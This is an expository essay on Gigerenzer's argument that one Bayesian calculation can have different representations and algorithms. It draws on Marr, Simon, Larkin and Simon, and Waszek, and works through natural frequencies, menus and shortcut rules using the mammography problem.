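# Gigerenzer's argument that one Bayesian calculation can have several representations and algorithms

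## What does it mean to say that one calculation has several representations?

The number thirty-one is 31 in Arabic numerals, XXXI in Roman numerals, and 11111 in binary notation, which has only the digits 0 and 1. Each of these is a representation of the number, a way of writing down or storing the same information. Anyone who knows the rules can turn one into another and back without losing anything.

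Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people judge under uncertainty, argues that a method of calculation works on information in one particular representation. The same calculation can therefore be short in one representation and laborious in another. His standard example is long division with Roman numerals, which he invites readers to try without first translating them into Arabic ones.

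Ninety-three divided by three can be written in Arabic or Roman numerals. In Arabic numerals, the school procedure goes column by column: 3 into 9 gives 3, 3 into 3 gives 1, and the answer is 31. In Roman numerals, the problem is XCIII divided by III. There are no columns, and the X before the C means ten less than a hundred, so neither symbol can be divided alone. One way to solve it is to break XC into nine Xs, then deal the nine Xs and three Is into three equal piles of XXXI. The answer is the same, but the procedure is different, and it would become very tedious with a divisor such as XLVII.

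With his colleague Ulrich Hoffrage, Gigerenzer applied this idea to a calculation that most people find hard, the one that Bayes' theorem describes.

### Bayes' theorem and the mammography problem

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a judgement about a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Psychologists often study it through medical tests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a problem that they adapted from a 1982 study by David Eddy. A woman aged forty takes part in routine screening for breast cancer, and her mammogram is positive. How likely is it that she has the disease? The problem supplies three numbers:

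- the base rate, which is how common the disease is among women like her: 1%;
- the hit rate, which is how often the test is positive when a woman has the disease: 80%;
- the false alarm rate, which is how often the test is positive when she does not: 9.6%.

The quantity to find is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is known. Write H for the hypothesis that she has cancer, –H for the hypothesis that she does not, and D for the data, here the positive test. The upright bar stands for "given", so p(D|H) is the hit rate and p(D|–H) is the false alarm rate. The theorem starts from two products:

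T = p(H) × p(D|H)

F = p(D|–H) × p(–H)

T is the share of all screened women who have cancer and test positive, and F is the share who test positive without having it. The posterior probability is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

p(H|D) = T / (T + F)

The answer is 7.8%.

Few people come close to the correct answer. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the probability to be between 70% and 80%. That is close to the hit rate, which is instead the proportion of women with cancer who test positive. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and many after them, concluded from errors like this one that people do not reason by the rules of probability. Gigerenzer objected that the experimenters had almost always given people the information in a single representation, as probabilities or percentages.

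### The argument

Gigerenzer states the argument most briefly in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning*, a short commentary of 1996, where he writes that "algorithms need information, and information needs to be represented". An algorithm here is any step-by-step procedure, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

1. Information always comes in some representation. A base rate may arrive as a percentage, a fraction, a count of patients or a diagram, but it has to arrive as something.
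2. An algorithm works on information in a particular representation.
3. Two representations that hold the same information can require different algorithms, and one of these may be much simpler than the other.
4. Success therefore depends on a match between the presentation format, the form in which a reasoner receives the problem, and the processing format, the form in which the reasoner calculates.

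Gigerenzer uses a pocket calculator to illustrate how an algorithm depends on the form of its input. The calculator's multiplication algorithm is designed for Arabic numerals. If someone wants to multiply thirty-one by three and enters the binary forms, 11111 and 11, the display shows 122221 instead of 1011101, which is ninety-three in binary. The calculator multiplied correctly, but it treated the inputs as the decimal numbers 11,111 and 11. Gigerenzer warns against concluding from such output that a calculator cannot multiply, and he thinks the same caution is due to people who give wild answers to problems stated in percentages.

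Hardly anyone would dispute the first two of the four steps, that information needs some form and that a procedure for Arabic numerals fails on Roman ones. Anyone can check the third, that equivalent forms can require different amounts of work, by counting operations. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of cognitive science, had already distinguished equivalence of information from equivalence of computation. For the mammography problem, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage show that counts of cases reduce the formula above to one addition and one division. The last step is an empirical claim about people. Fewer operations need not lead to more correct answers, and people may calculate in a different format from the one they are given.

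### Marr's levels and Feynman's remark

Gigerenzer took much of this from David Marr, a vision scientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. A representation that makes some information explicit leaves other information in the background. For example, the number thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII. The Arabic form makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary form how it breaks down into powers of two. It is therefore easy to see from an Arabic numeral whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the opposite is true of binary numerals.

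Marr held that a full understanding of any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, and he explained them with a supermarket cash register.

- **Computational theory** covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. It should add because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference to the total, and a returned item cancels its own price. These conditions together define addition, however anyone writes the numbers.
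- **Representation and algorithm** covers how the device computes it. A cash register usually takes Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine.
- **Hardware implementation** covers the physical means. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, with a brain in place of wires and transistors.

Gigerenzer's claim is about the level of representation and algorithm. By Bayes' theorem, the answer to the mammography problem is 7.8% in any notation, but a reasoner can work with percentages, counts or areas in a drawing, and the steps depend on that choice. A physician who fails with percentages might therefore have some grasp of what should be computed but have trouble with that notation and its procedure.

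A representation makes some procedures easy and others hard, but it does not determine which one a person will use. Marr wrote that the choice of algorithm often depends "rather critically" on the representation, but that even a fixed representation usually leaves several algorithms open. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found this in their own data, where participants who received percentages sometimes used shortcuts that came close to the exact answer with less work.

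Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also appeal to the physicist Richard Feynman. In *The Character of Physical Law* (1967), Feynman states the law of gravitation in three ways. In Newton's version, bodies exert forces on one another across a distance. In the field version, every point in space has a number, the potential, which depends only on the point's immediate neighbourhood. In the minimum-principle version, a particle travelling between two places in a given time takes the path for which a certain quantity is smallest. All three versions have exactly the same consequences, so no experiment can decide between them, but Feynman thought them psychologically different and "completely unequivalent when you are trying to guess new laws".

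Feynman was talking about which formulation of a theory best suggests the next one. Once Einstein supposed that no signal travels faster than light, Newton's version, with its instantaneous forces, became hopelessly complicated to extend, while the field version and the minimum principle stayed neat. Feynman made no claim about which formulation lets a student reach a known answer fastest. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage draw the broader lesson that mathematically equivalent representations can make a difference to human understanding. Feynman's remark illustrates this, but Marr's account of numerals is much closer to what they go on to argue about calculation.

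### From the 1993 chapter to the 1996 commentary

The argument appears in Gigerenzer's 1993 chapter "The bounded rationality of probabilistic mental models". Collins (2019) reproduces the central passage in a blog post, *Three algorithmic views of human judgment*. Gigerenzer was writing about a long debate over human rationality. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen held that people possess sound statistical algorithms and go wrong only when factors such as inattention or wishful thinking interfere. Kahneman and Tversky held that people rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that follow no statistical theory. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett, who had trained people in statistical principles and studied how far the training carried over, concluded that people have both statistical algorithms and heuristics. Gigerenzer complained that all sides argued about which algorithms the mind contains without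 asking what representation those algorithms would need. The passage follows Marr closely and even uses his example of recognising powers of ten.

In their 1995 *Psychological Review* paper, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made this general point testable. They wrote out the Bayesian calculation for several ways of stating the same problem, compared how much work each one required, and predicted that people would reason correctly more often when there was less work to do. They also distinguished the format of the information (probabilities or counts, for instance) from what they called its menu, the way the information is divided into pieces.

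The 1996 commentary, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, was a reply to Jonathan Koehler's article on the neglect of base rates. Gigerenzer opens it by describing his application for an American green card, which required an HIV test. While driving to the consulate in Frankfurt, he wondered what a positive result would mean. He knew the figures as percentages, with a base rate of 0.02% among German men, a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. He could not work through the formula while driving, so he imagined 10,000 men instead. Two would have the virus and would very probably test positive, as would about 50 of the others. So about 2 of the 52 men with positive results would be infected, or roughly 4%.

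*The Psychology of Good Judgment* (Gigerenzer, 1996) presents the argument to doctors. It repeats a premise from the 1995 paper, that evolution fitted human reasoning to counts of cases. His reasons are that for most of history people met information one case at a time, and that percentages are only a few hundred years old. The main argument does not need this premise. The procedures children learn at school for Arabic numerals suit those numerals and fail on Roman ones, even though Arabic numerals are also a recent invention.

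### On paper and in the head

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say their terms refer to external representations, recorded on paper or another physical medium. They make no specific claims about representations inside people's minds, though they allow that their results may bear on these too. This restriction is sensible because an experimenter controls little beyond what is printed on the sheet. But their argument depends on the representation "with which the algorithm works", which may differ from the one on the sheet. To narrow this gap, they asked participants to write down their reasoning as they worked, and counted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the written steps fitted a Bayesian calculation.

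The presentation format and the processing format can differ because people can convert one into the other. Almost anyone dividing XCIII by III will convert the problem to 93 divided by 3, work out 31 and write down XXXI. The presentation format is Roman and the processing format is Arabic. Gigerenzer did something similar on the road to Frankfurt, when he received percentages and calculated with imaginary men. Marr describes the same choice in engineering. People want to enter and read decimal numbers, but electronic circuits are better suited to binary ones, so a designer can either convert the numbers on the way in and out or build less efficient circuits that work in decimal. Marr wrote that general-purpose computers mostly convert and pocket calculators mostly do not. *So You Think You're a Bayesian*, a post on the web forum LessWrong whose author has since given up its views, describes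 calculators as working in binary. The calculator example holds in either case, because the keys accept decimal digits however the circuits work.

Recent work on arithmetic suggests that the written form of numbers affects mental calculation as well as the conversion before it, so the mind probably does not calculate in a neutral code of its own. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne (2025) had 21 students add up lists of single digits that appeared one at a time, so that the running total existed only in the student's head. Students got 17.1% of the lists wrong when a sum landed exactly on a round number, such as 15 + 5, and 23.3% when none did, although the lists had almost the same lengths and totals. Twenty is round because we write numbers in base ten (in binary it is 10100), so the notation was affecting steps that nobody had written down. Neth and Payne also cite research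 on Basque, in which the word for thirty-five means "twenty and fifteen". Basque speakers are faster at 20 + 15 than at 25 + 10, even when they read and type ordinary numerals.

These are small sums done by practised adders, a very different task from Bayesian problems about breast cancer screening. But they suggest that the format in which a person calculates can depend on habit and language as well as on how the problem is written. People may also abandon a helpful format when they solve a Bayesian problem. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) describes participants who received counts of cases and converted them back into probabilities before calculating.

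## When are two representations equivalent?

In 1978, during a debate about whether the mind stores pictures as well as sentences, Herbert Simon proposed a way to check whether two forms of a problem hold the same information. Any account of what a representation contains has to use some language, which is itself a representation. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* therefore compares representations with one another and defines two ways in which they can be equivalent.

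Two representations are informationally equivalent if someone can construct each from the other without losing information. The sentence "distance equals average velocity times time" and the formula S = w × T are equivalent in this sense. A solid cube with one face marked as the front is not equivalent to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Anyone who has the solid cube can produce the drawing, but nobody can tell from the drawing which face is the front.

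Two representations are computationally equivalent if a system can draw the same conclusions from each with about the same amount of computation. Simon also allowed equivalence "in the extended sense", where the amounts may differ by a constant factor. His example was a pair of IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, which processed information in essentially the same way but at different speeds. He needed this looser version to compare computer simulations with people, whose basic operations take a different length of time. The factor must be the same for every question. If one question takes twice as long in one representation as in the other, and another question takes fifty times as long, the two are not equivalent even in the extended sense.

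### Do the two lines cross?

Simon illustrated the difference with a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. The line EF joins the midpoint E of AB to the midpoint F of CD and cuts the rectangle into two squares. Does EF cross the diagonal AC inside the rectangle?

A reasoner who has only these sentences and the axioms of plane geometry must prove that the lines meet. In one proof, A and D lie on the same side of the line through E and F because AD is parallel to EF. F lies between D and C, so C is on the opposite side of this line from D and A. The segment AC must then cross the line at some point G. Every point between A and C is inside the rectangle, and the only part of the line inside the rectangle is EF, so G is on EF. The proof is short, but the reasoner has to find it among many steps that lead nowhere.

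With coordinates, we can put D at (0, 0), C at (2, 0), B at (2, 1) and A at (0, 1). E is then (1, 1) and F is (1, 0). The line through E and F is x = 1, and the line through A and C is y = 1 − x/2. The lines meet at (1, 1/2), the centre of the rectangle. This takes some algebra but no ingenuity, because the same routine works for any two lines.

With a drawing, we look and see that the lines cross.

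Simon judged that people would find the axioms hardest and the drawing easiest, and that most people who hear the problem in words promptly form a mental picture. His evidence was informal, and he invited readers to try the tasks themselves. He also asked people to imagine a line from B to F in the same rectangle, meeting the diagonal at H and with its midpoint at J, and to say whether JH is longer or shorter than HF. Most of them, working in their heads, answered correctly that it is shorter, but fewer than half could say that HF is exactly twice as long. The ratio is easy to find with coordinates, because H lies 1/3 of a unit to the right of F, and J lies another 1/6 to the right of H. So for the same figure, a mental picture is better for finding out whether two lines cross and worse for finding a ratio of lengths.

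### Lists, arrays and a basement full of files

Simon took his general account of representation from computing. He wrote that we define a representation by specifying a data type, which is a way of organising information, and the basic or "fast" operations a system can perform on it. In a list, the fast operation goes from one item to the next. In an array, it fetches the item at given coordinates.

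Suppose a program stores a thousand names in order, either in a linked list or in an array. To reach the 700th name in the list, it must follow 699 links from the first name, while in the array it can go there directly. To insert a new name after the tenth, it only changes the links around that place in the list, but in the array it must renumber the 990 names that follow. Both forms contain the same names in the same order, but which one is faster depends on the task.

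The definition doesn't specify where the names are physically stored. Names that are next to each other in a list can be far apart in a computer's memory, as long as the machine stores the address of the next name with each one. Simon's account is therefore at the level that Marr called representation and algorithm.

In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, the philosopher David Waszek (2023) argues that for Simon a representation is nothing more than its set of fast operations. He gives the example of an imaginary university that keeps student files in a basement. If the archivists shelve the files by student number, they can find number 4,071 at once, but they have to go through every file to find a student who has forgotten the number. If they shelve by name, they can find that student easily, but they must make room on the shelves for each new file. If they instead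 keep the files in number order and add an alphabetical index, staff upstairs who ask for files by name will notice no difference from an archive shelved by name. On Simon's account, the archive now has an alphabetical representation, even though the files are still in number order.

### What a diagram adds

Nine years later, Simon returned to the subject with Jill Larkin, a psychologist who studied how people learn science. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987), they compared diagrams on paper with written sentences. They called a representation sentential if its items form a single sequence, and diagrammatic if each item has a location on a plane. They also widened the idea of a representation to include the rules a solver knows and how the solver's attention moves.

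One of their problems has three pulleys, two weights and several ropes, all in balance, and asks for the ratio of the second weight to the first. Suppose the first weight is 1. The rope that holds it has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A, so the rope that holds up pulley A carries 2. That rope runs over pulley B and under pulley C, so pulley C pulls up on the second weight with a force of 2 + 2 = 4. The first rope also pulls up on the second weight with a force of 1, so the second weight is 5.

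Larkin and Simon counted the work needed to find the facts for these steps. A solver who searches a list of the facts item by item makes 138 checks to draw seven inferences. Many of these checks only establish that something is absent, such as another rope holding the weight. When the facts are arranged by location, the solver draws the same seven inferences, but the next fact needed is always at the current location or an adjacent one. The solver could make at most three false starts, and each would fail immediately.

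Larkin and Simon's second problem, from geometry, concerns explicitness. It describes two parallel lines and two lines that cross them, and asks for a proof that the resulting triangles are congruent. The text doesn't list the points, angles and sides that the proof requires. Their program started with 15 items and needed 41 steps to add another 78, mostly points, segments and angles. The geometrical reasoning took five more steps. They assumed that anyone looking at a drawing gets the additional items "at essentially zero cost".

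Larkin and Simon got these counts from a model they designed, and did not time any human solvers. The count of 138 depends on their assumption that a reader of sentences searches in a fixed order, and the advantage in the geometry problem depends on treating vision as effortless. Both assumptions are reasonable as rough descriptions. Larkin and Simon also said that diagrams help only people who know the procedures for using them. They thought this explained why physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Similarly, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, even though they know the language and both alphabets.

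### Waszek's objection

Larkin and Simon wrote that anyone comparing two representations for computational equivalence must compare "both data and operators". Waszek argues that this requirement changes what they were comparing. Their count for the pulley problem measures one use of the drawing, going from an object to whatever touches it. A table listing the ropes attached to each pulley would allow the same moves, so by Simon's definition the table and the drawing would be the same representation. The model covers none of the other ways people can use the drawing, such as spotting a symmetry or finding the lowest weight.

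The same drawing can also count as two representations. A person with training in geometry immediately sees that two angles are "alternate interior" angles (equal angles on opposite sides of a line that cuts two parallels), while a beginner has to work this out. Larkin and Simon did not include such patterns among those their program detected automatically, because they doubted that everyone finds them obvious. Waszek therefore concludes that, on Simon's account, we can compare representations only together with a way of using them.

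Waszek partly accepts the objection that drawings suit human eyes in a way that sentences do not, but points out that nobody has a general account of which patterns people can learn to see quickly, and that people would still need training to see them.

Work on how representations express constraints gives a somewhat better reply. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, also in 1978, asked whether the rules of a subject are part of a representation's structure or whether the user has to add them. Cheng's *Electrifying diagrams for learning* (2002) summarises Palmer's question and illustrates it with a notation for electrical circuits. In this notation a component is a rectangle whose height is the voltage and whose width is the current. The slope of the diagonal is then the resistance, and the area is the power. A box 6 high and 2 wide therefore has a resistance of 3 and a power of 12, and no box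 can break Ohm's law. With equations, a student can write V = 6, I = 2 and r = 4, and will find the mistake only by remembering the law and checking. The notations differ in this respect whoever uses them, though a person still has to learn to read height as voltage. In Cheng's experiment, learners who used the boxes learned more than those who used equations.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, in *The Impact of Information Representation on Bayesian Reasoning* (1996), quote Palmer's warning that "no form of representational equivalence guarantees that performance characteristics will be the same". Cheng reports a 1985 finding by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon that one version of a problem can be more than ten times as hard as another with the same formal structure.

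### Are Roman numerals so bad?

Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is that Roman numerals make arithmetic laborious. Zhang and Norman (1993) start from the same belief in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, where they say "we all know" that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. They break the multiplication of two terms, such as 70 × 20, into five steps. A person has to find the power of ten in each number, add the powers, find the basic values (7 and 2), multiply them, and attach the power of ten to the product. With Arabic numerals, position on the page shows the powers of ten, so paper can support three of the steps. Greek letter numerals, where omicron stands for 70 and kappa for 20, don't show the powers, so a person has to do all five steps mentally. Zhang and Norman did not apply the five steps to Roman numerals, and they did not time anyone. Their *A Representational Analysis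 of Numeration Systems* (1995) develops the analysis at greater length, again using multiplication.

Addition is fairly easy in Roman numerals. To add LXXIII and XXVII, you put all the symbols together, which gives L, four Xs, a V and five Is. Then you exchange five Is for a V, two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L, and two Ls for C, or 100. You only need to know how many of each symbol make the next. In Arabic numerals the work is shorter, with two columns and a carry, but a child first has to learn that 3 + 7 is 10 and many facts like it.

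Roman numerals are less well suited to multiplication. One method multiplies every symbol of one numeral by every symbol of the other. LXXIII has six symbols and XXVII has five, which makes thirty small products, while 73 × 27 needs only four. Most of the thirty are easy. Multiplying by I changes nothing, and multiplying by X turns I into X, V into L and L into D. Only V is awkward here, since five Ls make CCL. After the exchanges, the total is MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971.

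Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, made this kind of comparison systematically, using step-by-step models of addition and multiplication in both systems. They concluded that Roman numerals are "computationally similar" to Arabic ones, and that calculating with them requires a person to hold or do less in the head. The systems are still not equivalent, even in Simon's extended sense, because the extra work in the examples above is slight for addition and considerable for multiplication, so no single factor relates them. But the gap is bounded, because a number ten times as large needs one more Arabic digit and at most a few more Roman symbols, at least until the letters run out after M. With tally marks, it needs ten times as many strokes.

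Experiments with people are rarer, and a fair one has to account for participants' practice with Arabic numerals since childhood. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, did this by inventing new symbols. They showed 204 adults twelve expressions in order of size, sixty times, without explaining the rules. Half of the participants saw a Roman-like system, in which each symbol has a fixed value, and the other half saw an Arabic-like system, in which a symbol's value depends on its position. Participants then judged which of two expressions was larger. Both groups learned their system well enough to compare expressions they had never seen, and the Roman-like group did slightly better. Weiers and colleagues also report an earlier study by Krajcsi and Szabó (2012), who explained the rules and found that people compared and added better in the Roman-like notation.

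Neither experiment included multiplication or division, and Schlimm and Neth modelled only addition and multiplication. Gigerenzer's example is long division. So the evidence shows that Roman numerals are better than their reputation for some tasks, but it doesn't show how poorly they work for division.

There is also little evidence that the Romans used their numerals for written calculation. *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017), a news item about classroom days at the University of Reading, describes Roman pupils working sums on an abacus or a counting board with dried beans. Zhang and Norman classify the Roman counting board as a system in which position carries value, as it does in Arabic numerals. If so, Romans wrote numbers in one format and calculated in another. Part of the difficulty a modern reader has with LXXIII × XXVII on paper comes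 from lacking the board and the training to use it.

### What this means for frequencies and probabilities

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer claim that counts of cases are simpler than probabilities, meaning that the solver performs fewer additions, multiplications and divisions, and performs them on whole numbers instead of fractions. Their claim compares two procedures, each working on its own format.

Strictly, the formats are not even informationally equivalent. Suppose that 10 women in a sample of 1,000 have breast cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The three percentages in the mammography problem can be calculated from these counts, but they don't give the sample size. This doesn't affect the answer to the mammography problem, because 8 out of 103 and 80 out of 1,030 are the same proportion. It would matter for judging how far to trust the hit rate, since 8 cases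 out of 10 are much weaker evidence for 80% than 8,000 out of 10,000.

Waszek's point also applies to the word "simpler". A solver who turns percentages into counts, as Gigerenzer did on the road to Frankfurt, has to convert them but then has an easy calculation, while one who turns counts into percentages does extra work and still has the harder calculation left. For a spreadsheet that already contains the formula, the difference in computation is negligible. The claim therefore has to name the procedure and the solver. Stated in full, it is that people with ordinary schooling compute less when they work directly on counts than when they apply Bayes' formula to percentages.

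A claim that two representations are equivalent also has to specify the question they are used to answer. Suppose one test detects 8 out of 10 cases of a disease and another detects 33 out of 42. To decide which has the higher hit rate, most people would want the percentages, 80% and about 79%.

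## How is the same Bayesian answer calculated in each format?

A solver who puts the three rates of the mammography problem (1%, 80% and 9.6%) into Bayes' formula has five operations to carry out:

1. 1 − .01 = .99, the share of screened women who do not have cancer
2. .01 × .80 = .008, the share who have cancer and test positive
3. .99 × .096 = .09504, the share who test positive without having cancer
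4. .008 + .09504 = .10304, the share who test positive
5. .008 / .10304 = .0776, the posterior probability

Someone working without paper has to remember .008 during the third and hardest step, and can easily misplace a decimal point.

With counts, two operations are enough. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Of those 10, 8 showed a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 who were healthy. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only this:

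8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 = .0777

The last digit differs from the one above because 9.6% of 990 is 95.04, and she cannot have met a fraction of a patient.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derived seven results by comparing calculations of this kind. The results are mathematical, so they hold whether or not anyone reasons this way. Result 1 is that the calculation is simpler with counts. Result 2 is that the physician has to attend to only two numbers, 8 and 95, and can forget how many people she has seen and how many of them were ill. Result 3 follows from this and is that she can ignore the base rate. That seems strange at first, because since the 1970s psychologists have criticised people for neglecting base rates.

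### Why the base rate drops out

Suppose the physician has seen n people, of whom h were ill. Of the ill people, a had the symptom, and of the healthy people, b had it. The base rate is then h/n and the hit rate is a/h. Bayes' formula multiplies them:

(h / n) × (a / h) = a / n

Multiplying the share of ill people, h/n, by the hit rate, a/h, gives a/n, because h cancels. In the same way, multiplying the share of healthy people, (n − h)/n, by the false alarm rate, b/(n − h), gives b/n. The formula then divides a/n by the sum of a/n and b/n, where n cancels too, leaving a/(a + b). Converting the counts into rates required dividing by the size of each group, and most of the calculation in Bayes' formula undoes those divisions.

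The base rate still affects the answer because it affects the counts, so the physician can get the right answer without thinking about how common the disease is. If the disease were twice as common, she would have met 20 ill people and 980 healthy ones. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate, about 16 of the ill people and 94 of the healthy ones would have shown the symptom, and the answer would be 16/110, or 14.5%.

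This works only under natural sampling, which means taking cases as they come, without deciding in advance how many ill and how many healthy people to include. In *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* (2018), Kleiter restates a proof he first published in 1994 that the base rates in Bayes' theorem are redundant under natural sampling. In a commentary, *Implications of natural sampling in base-rate tasks* (2007), he adds that experiments using natural sampling therefore cannot show whether people understand the conditional probabilities in the theorem. A student who answers "8 out of 103" may or may not know how the answer would change if the disease were rarer.

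### Counts that have lost the base rate

Researchers often do decide in advance how many people to include. To find out how well a test works, they might recruit 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without. At the rates in the mammography problem, 800 women in the first group would test positive and 96 in the second. Anyone who applied the physician's rule to these counts would get

800 / (800 + 96) = 89%

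instead of 7.8%. The arithmetic is right, and 89% would be the correct answer for a population in which half of the women had cancer. The researchers created such a population when they recruited equal groups.

The same thing happens if someone rescales natural frequencies so that each group totals 1,000, turning 8 of 10 into 800 of 1,000. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, describe the base rate as "filtered out" of such normalised frequencies. They had called their format the "frequency format" in their 1995 paper, but many readers took this to mean counts of any kind, so they adopted the narrower term "natural frequencies".

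Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, describe two ways to get from normalised frequencies to the correct answer. A solver can turn 800 of 1,000 back into 8 of 10 and 96 of 1,000 back into 95 of 990, then use the physician's rule. Or the solver can treat 800 and 96 of 1,000 as the probabilities .80 and .096 and use Bayes' formula. Both ways need the base rate again and take more work than the physician's calculation.

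Whole numbers alone do not make the problem easy. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a 2015 review, treats the type of number and the sampling structure as separate properties of a problem. Either kind of sampling can produce whole numbers or percentages. According to Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, "1 of 10" is a natural frequency only when it is part of a set of counts that all come from the same sample.

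Percentages of groups have the same limitation as normalised frequencies. The problem can be reworded to say that 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of women with breast cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without it also test positive. These are relative frequencies, which describe groups of women instead of one woman's chances. But the numbers are the same as before, so the calculation takes the same five operations (Result 7).

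### Three menus

The physician's calculation differs from the textbook one in format, because it uses counts instead of probabilities, and in menu, because it uses two pieces of information instead of three. The standard menu contains the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The short menu contains how often the evidence occurs and how often it occurs together with the hypothesis. Each menu can be written in probabilities or in counts.

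In probabilities, the short menu for the mammography problem says that a woman has a 10.3% chance of testing positive and a 0.8% chance of both having cancer and testing positive. The solver has one operation to carry out:

.008 / .103 = .078

With probabilities, the calculation is simpler in the short menu than in the standard one (Result 5). The 1995 paper also tests a hybrid menu, which contains the base rate, the hit rate and the overall chance of a positive test. With this menu, the solver needs two operations: multiplying .01 by .80 and dividing by .103.

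When the information is given as counts, the menu makes almost no difference to the calculation (Result 6). In the standard menu, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of every 10 women with it test positive, and 95 of every 990 women without it also test positive. The solver needs only 8 and 95. The short menu gives 8 and 103, so the solver doesn't have to add 8 and 95.

The short menu requires one division in either format, 8/103 in counts or .008/.103 in probabilities, so the calculations differ only in whether they use whole numbers or decimals. Yet in the 1995 experiments, people solved the version in counts 50% of the time and the version in probabilities 28% of the time. The number of operations cannot explain this gap. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage include whole numbers in their definition of "computationally simpler", but they do not say how much more effort an operation on decimals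 takes than one on whole numbers.

The menus can also be drawn as two trees that contain the same four counts. The usual tree starts with 1,000 women and divides them into 10 with cancer and 990 without, then divides each group by test result. The other tree first divides the women into 103 who test positive and 897 who test negative. The 103 then divide into 8 with cancer and 95 without, and the 897 into 2 with cancer and 895 without. In this second tree, the answer, 8 out of 103, can be read from a single branch. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* gives a business example. A company buys 300 items from supplier A, of which 45 are defective, and 700 from supplier B, of which 70 are defective. If the tree begins with the suppliers, the manager has to add 45 and 70 to find the total number of defective items. A tree that begins with the 115 defective items already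 shows that 45 of them, or 39%, came from supplier A.

In all of these versions, someone has to sort the cases. The physician did it over a lifetime by remembering her patients, and in an experiment the psychologist does it before printing the sheet. Hoffrage and colleagues accept this and say the benefit is that the representation "does part of the computation".

### Cutting a beam

One participant in the 1995 studies, who did not know Bayes' theorem, solved the problems by drawing a beam and cutting pieces from it instead of calculating with numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate the method with a problem about German measles, in which 0.5% of children have severe prenatal damage. The mother had German measles in early pregnancy in 40% of these cases, and in 0.01% of the cases without such damage. The task is to find how likely it is that a child has severe damage if the mother had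 German measles.

Imagine that the beam is 10 metres long and represents all children.

1. Cut off a piece from the right end for the base rate. For 0.5%, this piece is 5 cm long.
2. Keep the part of this piece that corresponds to the hit rate. For 40%, this is 2 cm.
3. From the remaining 9.95 metres on the left, cut off the part that corresponds to the false alarm rate. For 0.01%, this is about 1 mm.
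4. Compare the piece from the right with both pieces together. This gives 2 cm out of 2.1 cm, or about 95%.

These are the same operations as in Bayes' formula, except that the participant cuts the beam instead of multiplying. The drawing also makes it easy to see which parts of the calculation hardly affect the answer. For example, taking the 1 mm from the whole beam instead of from the 9.95 metres would make no noticeable difference.

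### Four shortcuts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe three simple shortcuts of this kind and a fourth that combines them. Each works well only under certain conditions.

| Shortcut | When it works | What the solver does | German measles (exact answer 95.3%) | Mammography (exact answer 7.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event | The base rate is very small | Uses the false alarm rate as it is, without multiplying by the share of healthy cases | 95.2% | 7.7% |
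| Big hit rate | The hit rate is close to 100% | Uses the base rate as it is, without multiplying by the hit rate | 98.0% | 9.5% |
| Comparison | True positives are much rarer than false ones, or much more common | Divides the smaller group by the larger instead of by the total | 95.0% | 8.4% |
| Quick-and-clean | All three conditions hold | Divides the base rate by the false alarm rate | 98.0% | 10.4% |

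For German measles, true positives are much more common than false ones, so the last two shortcuts work in reverse. The solver divides the smaller group by the larger and subtracts the result from 100%.

The quick-and-clean shortcut suits routine HIV tests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give the example of a "Mr. Quick", for whom the base rate is .002, the hit rate is .99 and the false alarm rate is .02. He divides .002 by .02 and gets .10, while Bayes' theorem gives .09. On Gigerenzer's drive to Frankfurt, he could have used the shortcut to get his 4% in one step, by dividing 0.02% by 0.5%.

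The shortcuts can fail badly when their conditions do not hold. One of the 1995 problems describes a pregnancy test with a base rate of 20 in 1,000 and false alarms in 5 of 980 cases. Dividing the base rate by the false-alarm rate gives 3.9, which cannot be a probability. The reverse shortcut gives about 74%, compared with the exact answer of 79%.

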